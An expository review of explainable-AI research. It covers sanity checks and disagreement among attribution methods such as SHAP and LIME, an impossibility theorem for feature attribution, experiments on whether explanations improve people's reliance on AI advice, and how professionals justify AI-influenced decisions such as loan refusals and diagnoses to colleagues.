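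Failing this test is strong evidence against using a method to find faults in a model, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour, since a method that turned the parameters into meaningless noise would also pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns that the test favours noisy maps, and that it may score a map well for changing even when the randomisation has barely affected the network's output.

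Researchers have since applied the same idea to mechanistic interpretability. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic interpretability measures as features from trained models. High scores therefore do not show that researchers have found anything the model uses. Interventions such as swapping Claude's Texas features for California ones are better evidence.

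### Building in the right answer

Researchers can also train a model to rely on a known feature and check whether an explanation identifies it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this when they trained a classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a more controlled version, using pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. One network learned to name the digit in a picture and another to name the shape. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed a test of this kind in 2018, which suggests that the earlier result depended partly on the pictures and the task.

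With a planted reason, the evaluator knows what to look for, but only roughly. The designers of the digit task know which object matters, but not which of its pixels the network relies on. A network may also rely on a clue that nobody planted. A method that finds a whole object may still miss a weak interaction between two entries on a credit record.

Even a fully known model does not always have a single correct explanation. The bank's formula is completely known, but its SHAP shares depend on the baseline. A benchmark that accepted only one set of shares would reward any method that used the matching baseline. Freiesleben and König consider many benchmarks even worse and call them advertising space, because researchers define a property, design a method to have it, and then compare that method with others built for different purposes.

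### When methods disagree

Practitioners rarely run any of these tests, but they often run several explanation methods on the same output and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found disagreements between methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

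Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the overlap between two lists of the k most important features:

Feature agreement = features on both lists ÷ k

They also checked whether the features appeared in the same order and with the same sign. On a network trained on COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked features in partly opposite orders for some people. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On pictures, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored large regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

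To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, the researchers showed pairs of them to 25 academics and practitioners. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and the gradient method Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. That is a test of plausibility, and it can lead people to pick the wrong explanation when the model has learned something odd.

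Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two measured faithfulness. The 86% that the paper prominently reports as lacking a principled approach is therefore 12 of these 14 people.

*GRANITE* (2026) identifies two causes of disagreement between comparable methods: they differ in how they remove a feature and in how they treat interactions between features. Both differences contributed to the disagreements in the loan examples, between LIME and SHAP and between two versions of SHAP.

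Changing the model can change the explanation even when the predictions stay the same. In 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that when models made the same predictions, differences in their attributions came mainly from the type of model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that feature rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained a model from a different random start.

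Caraker and colleagues also proved, and checked by computer, that some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another a model that relies more on the ratio. If the same ranking is used for both models and puts one input above the other, it must be wrong about one of them. They recommend averaging SHAP values over about 25 models and reporting the two inputs as tied. This is sensible for a bank that wants to know which facts predict default, but less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models scored her, and it may have relied more on her income than on the ratio.

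### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies even to one fixed model and an exact calculation. It concerns people who use an attribution to work out what would happen if an input changed, for example whether a somewhat higher income would lower an applicant's risk. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

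- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline's average output. Linear means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
- The family of possible models is rich. It must include models that behave in any way of interest near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.
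- The baseline includes some values outside the range of interest around the applicant.

Under these assumptions, any rule for detecting a behaviour from the attribution alone satisfies

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it. Specificity is its lowest chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and no rule can achieve a better combination.

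Suppose a model scores risk from income alone. The baseline income of £20,000 scores 0.8, and an applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.4. Completeness makes income's share −0.4, the difference between the two scores, whatever the model does at other incomes. Risk could still be falling at £30,000, or it could have reached its lowest point at £27,000 and begun to rise. The applicant gets the same −0.4 in both cases, so she cannot tell from it whether a pay rise would help.

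Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by keeping the function fixed near the applicant and changing it farther away until the share equals any number they choose. Linearity lets them do the same in models with many inputs.

The theorem covers the worst case. A particular bank's model may be smooth enough for SHAP to get the direction of a feature's effect right, and for linear models it always does. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tables of data, including one on credit approval, and three image collections. They compared what each method implied about a feature with what happened when they changed that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

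Changing the input and running the model again avoids the problem. If a model's output can never change faster than its input, the chance of detecting an effect with n random trials is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect worth detecting and δ is the range over which the input varies. Five trials give a 92% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 over a range of 0.05. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several inputs vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten inputs. A bank could run that many quickly, but an applicant without access to the model could not run any.

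A more recent test by intervention gave SHAP partial support. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect. For its direction, which matters most to someone who wants to change an outcome, the correlation was about −0.05, statistically no different from zero. The weights of a simple linear probe did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

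### The defenders' replies

Freiesleben and König think many of these criticisms expect too much, because any simple explanation must leave something out and different methods describe different aspects of the model. Sarpong and Commey add that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes little sense, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties the user wants.

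This is a good reply to much of what Krishna and colleagues found. LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares measure different things, so it would be surprising if they always matched. But the reply requires whoever presents an explanation to say which question it answers. Both accounts of the bankruptcy may have been correct answers to different questions, but the data scientist who received them did not know what the questions were. The reply also does not defend a method that fails at its own stated purpose, such as a map that is meant to help debug a network but looks the same when the network has learned nothing.

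Developers can also make a harmful model's explanations look harmless. Freiesleben and König respond that nobody can fool every method all the time, and recommend gathering more varied evidence. This evidence helps less than it seems to, because methods often disagree even about models that nobody has manipulated, so an auditor could not treat disagreement as a sign of manipulation.

Shanklin and colleagues develop the defence furthest. They argue that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, and that the explanation's purpose should guide what it claims. They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter. The procedure uses a form of SHAP to compare the applicant with an approved one, and reports the factors that account for the largest shares of the difference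 between their scores. In one invented case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under SHAP | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
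| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with room for two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. These reasons accurately reflect how responsibility for the score is divided, but they are a poor guide to finding errors. If the bank had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, she would have no reason to check that entry, although correcting it would help her most.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them would not always work either. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would show no effect for either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose narrows the choice of test but does not always settle it.

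### What would settle the matter

A bank can easily check a precise claim about one case by changing the fact in question and running the network again. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this kind of check into a general definition with two conditions. The attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the developers must have trained the model on inputs changed in the same way. If a bank sometimes hid applicants' incomes from its network during training, it could later hide one applicant's income without giving the network an unfamiliar kind of input. A bank that had already trained its network without such changes would have to retrain it first.

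Choosing between methods would take a larger experiment. Researchers would need realistic models whose workings they know, perhaps because they built them, and would need to state in advance what each method's explanations imply about those models. They could then test these predictions on changes they had not used to produce the explanations, with a randomised model and direct querying as comparisons. If SHAP predicted the effect of a higher income no better than the same number of direct queries, banks would have no reason to use it to advise applicants, though they might still use it to divide up the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline.

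## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An explanation can be completely faithful to a model without helping a loan officer make better lending decisions. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it, and few studies do this.

### How seldom researchers test it

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, reported some kind of human study.

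The true share is almost certainly higher. The search caught a paper only if a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word from a short list, which included "experiment", "test" and "interview" but not "study" or "participants". It could therefore miss a paper whose abstract described a user study with 200 participants. Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five tested a method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. For prominent research, one in five is probably the better estimate.

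Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen omitted the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recorded only whether participants found the output explainable, or which of two explanations they thought was better when one was obviously flawed, so their results cannot show whether anyone made better decisions.

### Measuring a better decision

In the standard experiment, three groups do the same task. One group works alone, a second sees the AI's recommendation, and a third sees the recommendation with an explanation. The difference in performance between the second and third groups is the effect of the explanation. Without the second group, researchers would credit the explanation with the benefit of the recommendation.

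Accuracy is the obvious measure, but it combines two kinds of behaviour:

Accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × C

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, F is how often people follow it when it is right, and C is how often they correct it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance requires both F and C to be high.

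Suppose a bank's model is right 75% of the time, and a loan officer follows 70% of its right recommendations and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. The officer's accuracy is 62.5%. Now suppose an explanation makes the officer accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, so that the officer follows 80% of the right ones and corrects only 30% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 67.5%, although the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting every recommendation would raise accuracy to 75%.

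Trust and satisfaction are even less informative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust. The review found only 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. The interventions tested, which included explanations, improved it in seven cases, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about loan officers or doctors.

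### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used a standard measure called Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction is

g = (average performance with AI − average performance in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

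By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made almost no difference to either result:

| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations (142 results) | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI without explanations (228 results) | 0.65 | −0.21 |

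This comparison is across experiments, and those with explanations may have used harder tasks or different models. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites another meta-analysis that addressed the question more directly. It found that AI advice improved performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

Results vary widely around the average, partly depending on how good people are at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

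### Experiments that point different ways

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. All of them saw a recommendation from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time, and half also saw a written explanation. The explanation raised accuracy by about three percentage points. This gain was significant on the planned one-sided test but smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. It came entirely from people following correct advice more often, as they were no better at catching wrong advice. Even the most accurate group scored 66.9%, below the 75% they would have reached by always following the recommendation.

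*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of an explanation. In the study, 27 students solved puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing. Each student answered alone, could change the answer after seeing the AI's, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the picture that mattered most.

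| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Only the prediction made the students more accurate, and only the explanation made them more confident. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. A larger experiment with 100 students also found no significant gain from either kind of explanation.

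The same team got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 students into four groups of 20 and showed all of them answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right 60% of the time. Students who saw only these answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw the model's written explanations scored 72.5% and were the only group to do better than the AI alone.

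| Experiment | What people saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars | Recommendation | 69.9% | 40.0% | about 62% |
| Used cars | Recommendation and explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | about 65% |
| LSAT | Recommendation | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Recommendation and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With explanations, the LSAT students got better at both accepting the AI's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make them agree with the AI. The students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

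### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for such differences. A person given an AI recommendation can accept it without effort, check it, or redo the task. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing. If reading the explanation takes as much work as the task itself, people have no reason to read it.

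In a simplified version of this account, checking is better than accepting when

c < s × (1 − p) × b

Whether it is worth checking an AI's answer depends on how often the AI is wrong, the value of a right answer, the chance that a check will catch and correct a mistake, and the effort of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a right answer is worth £10 and checks always work, checking is worthwhile only if the effort is valued at less than £2. If checks catch and correct only half the mistakes, the limit falls to £1. Checking must also take less effort than redoing the task.

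Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with about 80% accuracy. Some groups also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path passed through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably reduce overreliance, though the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, and people gave more right answers. DARPA's programme manager similarly concluded that explanations helped only when a task was hard enough.

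The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers presented the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong answers as with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the payment for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

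A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. The path does not show how a model found the exit, and in these studies there was no model. The path therefore helped people as a justification they could check at a glance.

### Does the account fit the other results?

This account fits the results of *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was right 80% of the time. Tutors took 6.7 seconds per item without AI and 10.3 with its verdict and written reasons. The others took 7.2 and 11.9 seconds, so both groups were slower with the reasons than unaided. As the account would predict, the reasons did not significantly improve accuracy. They made people accept more of the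 AI's answers, both right and wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found much the same with 320 people, who predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o supplied predictions and, for most groups, a paragraph of reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave none, and an unplanned analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

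In a task like this, easier reading would not have helped much. A paragraph can point out that a student has missed few classes, but the participant can already see that on the screen, and it doesn't show whether the student passed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify an answer, and that in most tasks no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

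The LSAT result shows that long written explanations can work when readers can verify them. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of the argument against the text. With the shape puzzles, students had to translate words back into pictures, much like the people who got written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues mention this difference as one possible cause, but they also used different models and explanations in the two tasks. Ease of checking also doesn't readily explain why another of their groups, which saw explanations written by human experts, scored only 55.5%. Students rated the experts' explanations as less clear than the model's, so they may have been harder to check, but nobody measured that.

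Higher stakes do not always help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures, with an AI's recommendation but no explanation. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and could expect a £4.50 bonus, while the other read that it was mild and could expect £1.50. The higher-stakes group took longer to decide but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. This conflicts with the maze study, in which more money led to less overreliance. A likely reason is that anyone who works at a maze long enough will find the exit, while extra time with an ambiguous picture may only increase doubt. In the formula, a higher b helps little if s is close to zero.

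The timing of an explanation may matter as much as the effort of using it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked doctors to diagnose patients from written symptoms and laypeople to answer science questions. When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. The researchers then showed reasons for the recommendation only when trust was low, and reasons against it only when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Participants had to report their trust after every case, just after learning the right answer. That would be hard to do in a bank, where a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

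Seeing the evidence directly may also help people more than reading an explanation of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly rated the underlying evidence as their most useful source, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Those who said they relied less on the AI tended to use the evidence more. These are self-reports, which may not match how participants made their decisions.

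The results suggest that explanations are of limited use to the loan officer. Nobody can verify on the day of the decision whether the applicant would repay, so a fluent paragraph about her risk is likely to make the officer agree with the system more often without getting better at telling when it is wrong. But if the explanation names the two missed payments in March, the officer can look them up and find out within minutes if they belong to someone else.

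### What would settle the matter

In most of these experiments, researchers inferred the effort of checking from the design of the task. A better test would measure it beforehand. Researchers could show one group each recommendation with its explanation and record how long people took to decide whether the recommendation was right, and how often they succeeded. Another group would do the task without the AI's help. If the account is correct, these figures should predict which explanations help a new set of people to correct wrong advice.

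The main experiment would also need a group that read equally long text with no useful content, since a pause alone might make people more careful. Srinivasan and Thomason found that forced pauses reduced overreliance. Another group should see the evidence without an explanation. The account would be in doubt if empty text worked as well as a checkable explanation, or if explanations that were quick and easy to check did not help people catch mistakes.

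Such an experiment would have to include many wrong recommendations. Each participant in the used-car study saw only about four, too few to measure small changes in how often people caught them. For lending, researchers could give loan officers old applications and plant errors in some of the records. They could score decisions on the unaltered applications by whether the borrower repaid, but only where the bank had made the loan, because nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

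## Defending a decision before one's peers

Colleagues who review a loan refusal have to judge it by the reasons the officer gives, because they cannot delay their review until the outcome is known.

### What colleagues ask

A colleague on the credit team already knows the bank's policy and so asks the loan officer different questions than the applicant would. The colleague asks what the officer checked besides the model's score, whether the officer considered a smaller loan and why that was not good enough, and which lending standard covers the case. The officer cannot answer any of these questions by saying that the model gave the applicant a score of 0.8.

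Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, argue that designers of AI systems should take a user's peers into account. Doctors, investigators and business experts have to justify their decisions to "expert peers" and superiors whether or not they used a computer. Ferreira and Monteiro infer that anyone whose decision an AI influenced needs to know how the AI reached its output. Their position paper presents no new data, and the inference holds only for some questions. An explanation of the model can show a colleague what it contributed, but judging whether a diagnosis is right requires evidence about the patient. Their main example, a system for reading chest X-rays, illustrates the need for evidence better than the need for an explanation.

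### Information from outside the X-ray

In *CheXplain*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed a prototype to help doctors understand a neural network that takes one chest X-ray and lists findings such as an enlarged heart. They first surveyed 38 radiologists, who read X-rays, and 39 referring physicians, who order them and act on the results. Both groups said that radiologists most often explain a reading by comparing the X-ray with the patient's earlier images or with other kinds of scan. Thirty-eight of the referring physicians said they were likely to trust a human radiologist, but only a third trusted an AI one. The referring physicians expected to want an explanation mainly when the AI contradicted their own view.

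A lung specialist, a radiologist and an allergist then helped to design eight features. Xie and colleagues class five of them as justifications, because they support a finding with information from outside the image:

- X-rays of other people with and without the finding
- X-rays for which the network gave the same finding a higher or lower probability
- how common the suspected disease is, and which facts make it more or less likely
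- the patient's own earlier X-rays
- X-rays of other patients about whom doctors had asked the same question

An invented example shows why a colleague might ask how common a disease is. Suppose the network flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who do not. The probability that a flagged patient has pneumonia is

P = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.1(1 − r))

If 2% of similar patients have the disease, the probability that this patient has it, given the X-ray result, is 14%. If 30% of them have it, because they all have a fever and a cough, the probability is 77%. A heat map of the X-ray could look the same in both cases, so it would not help a colleague decide whether the doctor was right to start treatment.

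Three paediatricians, an internist and two medical students tested the finished prototype. They rated the image comparisons as the most helpful features. They liked the idea of seeing how common a disease is, but most thought the system tried to do too much and might leave out other important factors.

The test also asked the six doctors why the AI had reached its findings. Before using the prototype, five could not say. Afterwards, all six said that the AI had compared the X-ray with normal and abnormal images and with the patient's earlier ones. Xie and colleagues count this as a better understanding, but the network looks at only one image. They also report that two participants wrongly thought it had analysed the earlier X-rays. The comparisons gave the doctors evidence for judging a finding but a false idea of how the network had produced it, so a doctor who told a colleague that the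 AI had compared this year's X-ray with last year's would be passing on a rationalisation.

### What doctors tell one another

Few researchers have asked doctors whether they would repeat an AI's explanation to a colleague. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, eight doctors from two epilepsy departments read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were an epileptic seizure, a faint, and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like an epileptic one but has a psychological cause. The doctors gave their own diagnosis and reasons, then rated three generated explanations. One cited two facts that supported the diagnosis, one described changes that would have led to a different diagnosis, and one ruled out the alternatives.

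The doctors found the explanations reasonably easy to understand but were reluctant to use them with a colleague, partly because nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was. In their own explanations, the doctors most often wrote that the case was typical of the disease. Excluding other diagnoses was second most common, and listing symptoms was third. These are close to what peers ask about: the accepted standard, the alternatives and the evidence.

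The designers had also made some of the explanations less faithful to the model. When a fact strongly influenced the model but medical experts did not consider it relevant to the diagnosis, the designers replaced it with a less influential fact that the experts did consider relevant. Making the explanations sound more medical did not overcome the doctors' reluctance.

A Norwegian hospital made more progress by copying how its clinicians settled a disagreement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* describes the development of a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers had expected clinicians to ask for methods such as SHAP or Grad-CAM. Then they watched three clinicians disagree about a video. The one who saw signs of the disorder replayed a ten-second passage and pointed at the screen. After the third replay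 the other two agreed with her, though none of them had put into words what they saw.

The developers therefore added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the passages that had raised the model's estimate. The model estimated one infant's risk at 76% after the clinicians had judged it low. Their specialist wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements. The infant did poorly on the assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the disorder, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

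The graph directs clinicians to evidence they can examine together, which mattered to the specialist because she would be accountable for the decision. It does not show which movements raised the risk. The study covered only nine infants and did not measure whether the graph improved diagnoses. Replaying a passage until everyone agrees could also spread one clinician's mistake to the others.

Colleagues may think less of a doctor for using AI at all. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional doctor treating a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three versions of the scenario.

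| How the doctor used generative AI | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Overall competence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main tool for the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments. They were volunteers from one American health system who answered in August and September 2024, and attitudes may have changed since. If the penalty persists, doctors have a reason not to mention the model when they explain a decision to colleagues. The experiment did not test whether they do this, or whether good medical reasons would make up for the lower ratings.

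### Generated reasons and share prices

Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, tested whether generated reasons help people judge if a prediction is right. Their program works with linear models and compares two numbers for each input:

Effect = weight × the input's value in this case

Importance = weight × the input's average value in cases of the predicted kind

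Suppose heavy debt contributes to most of a bank's refusals, but the model recommends refusing an applicant who owes very little. Debt then has high importance but a low effect, and the program reports it as missing evidence. A colleague would want to know this, because the usual reason for refusing is absent. An input with low importance but a high effect is exceptional evidence. It may be a rare but sound reason, or a sign that something has gone wrong. The program also reports counter-evidence, presents all of this in sentences, and adds short definitions from Wikipedia.

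In the experiment, a model predicted whether each of 487 large American companies would have a higher share price ten business days later. Thirty-three crowd workers with no special experience in investing or machine learning made 1,948 decisions to buy or avoid a stock. They saw the prediction alone, or with a chart of the main inputs, the generated text, or both.

| | Prediction only | With chart | With text | With both |
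|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Purchases that rose in price | 56.6% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Workers found the information helpful | 45.8% | 78.4% | 75.4% | 84.4% |

Biran and McKeown report that every kind of justification they tested made decisions significantly more accurate. People agreed with the model slightly less often when they saw both the chart and the text (81.3%) than when they saw neither (85.2%). Biran and McKeown take this as a sign that the reasons helped people notice when the model was wrong.

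The numbers do not support such a confident reading. Together, the published figures imply that about 79% of the stocks rose, so workers who bought everything would have been right 79% of the time. But they bought only about 22% of the stocks when they saw just the prediction, and 31% when they also saw the chart and text. Because most prices rose, buying more often would improve accuracy even if people chose no better. The agreement rates are also puzzling. The model predicted a rise for about half of the stocks, so workers who bought only 22% of them could not have agreed with it 85% of the time. The justifications made people more willing to buy and perhaps a little better at choosing, but that is weak evidence that they could recognise a wrong prediction. The workers were also not peers, and a financial analyst might have rejected some of the reasons outright.

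### Reasoning for an audience

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves to others and assess the reasons others gave them. On this view, most decisions come from intuition, and people look for reasons when they expect someone to ask for them. They tend to accept weak reasons for their own side but examine other people's more strictly, which would explain why colleagues may find a mistake that the decision-maker missed.

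In a 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others, people solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They later assessed arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not notice this rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their answer had been wrong.

One objection is that reasoning is also useful to people who have nobody to persuade, such as someone planning a journey or repairing an engine alone. It could have evolved for such tasks, with bias as a defect. Mercier and Sperber reply that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already believe. Whoever is right about evolution, the theory gives banks and hospitals a practical reason to have colleagues examine decisions, though this works only if some of the colleagues disagree. A credit team whose members have all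 treated low income as decisive for years is unlikely to challenge an officer who does the same, and discussing the case may only make them more confident.

Having a colleague present can also change how people use AI. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people who programmed with a human partner felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions and used less of its code. The effect was strongest when both partners could see every prompt and reply. One participant did not want their partner to look down on them for relying on AI. But using less of the AI's code does not necessarily make a program better.

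### Judges and analysts

Judges explain their decisions to higher courts as well as to defendants, but researchers know little about how judges use AI advice. *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It finds that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that large gaps remain in knowledge of how judges respond to them.

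There is just as little evidence on intelligence analysts. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), most studies in that field stop at drafting a report, short of a "verified, legally defensible intelligence product". In one evaluation it describes, no model wrote an acceptable report on the hard question of who was behind a cyberattack. None of the papers it reviews measured whether AI assistance improved decisions.

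Some researchers who analyse data have proposed ways to make the alternatives visible. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) suggests that authors have AI systems reanalyse their data before submitting a paper. If a different method changes the conclusion, the authors should explain why that method is unsuitable or admit that the conclusion depends on their choice. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) suggests that colleagues spot-check AI-assisted analyses and that a person or another AI look for places where an analysis is "confidently wrong". Reviewers could do all of this with the data, methods and results, without knowing why an AI system chose a particular analysis.

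### Proofs that an AI found

Mathematicians have an unusually strict and widely shared standard of justification. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying, without knowing how the program found the factors. Formal proofs extend this kind of check to whole theorems. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking, using a program such as Lean.

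In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. When a machine has checked a proof of the right statement, mathematicians are justified in accepting the theorem even if nobody can explain how the AI found the proof.

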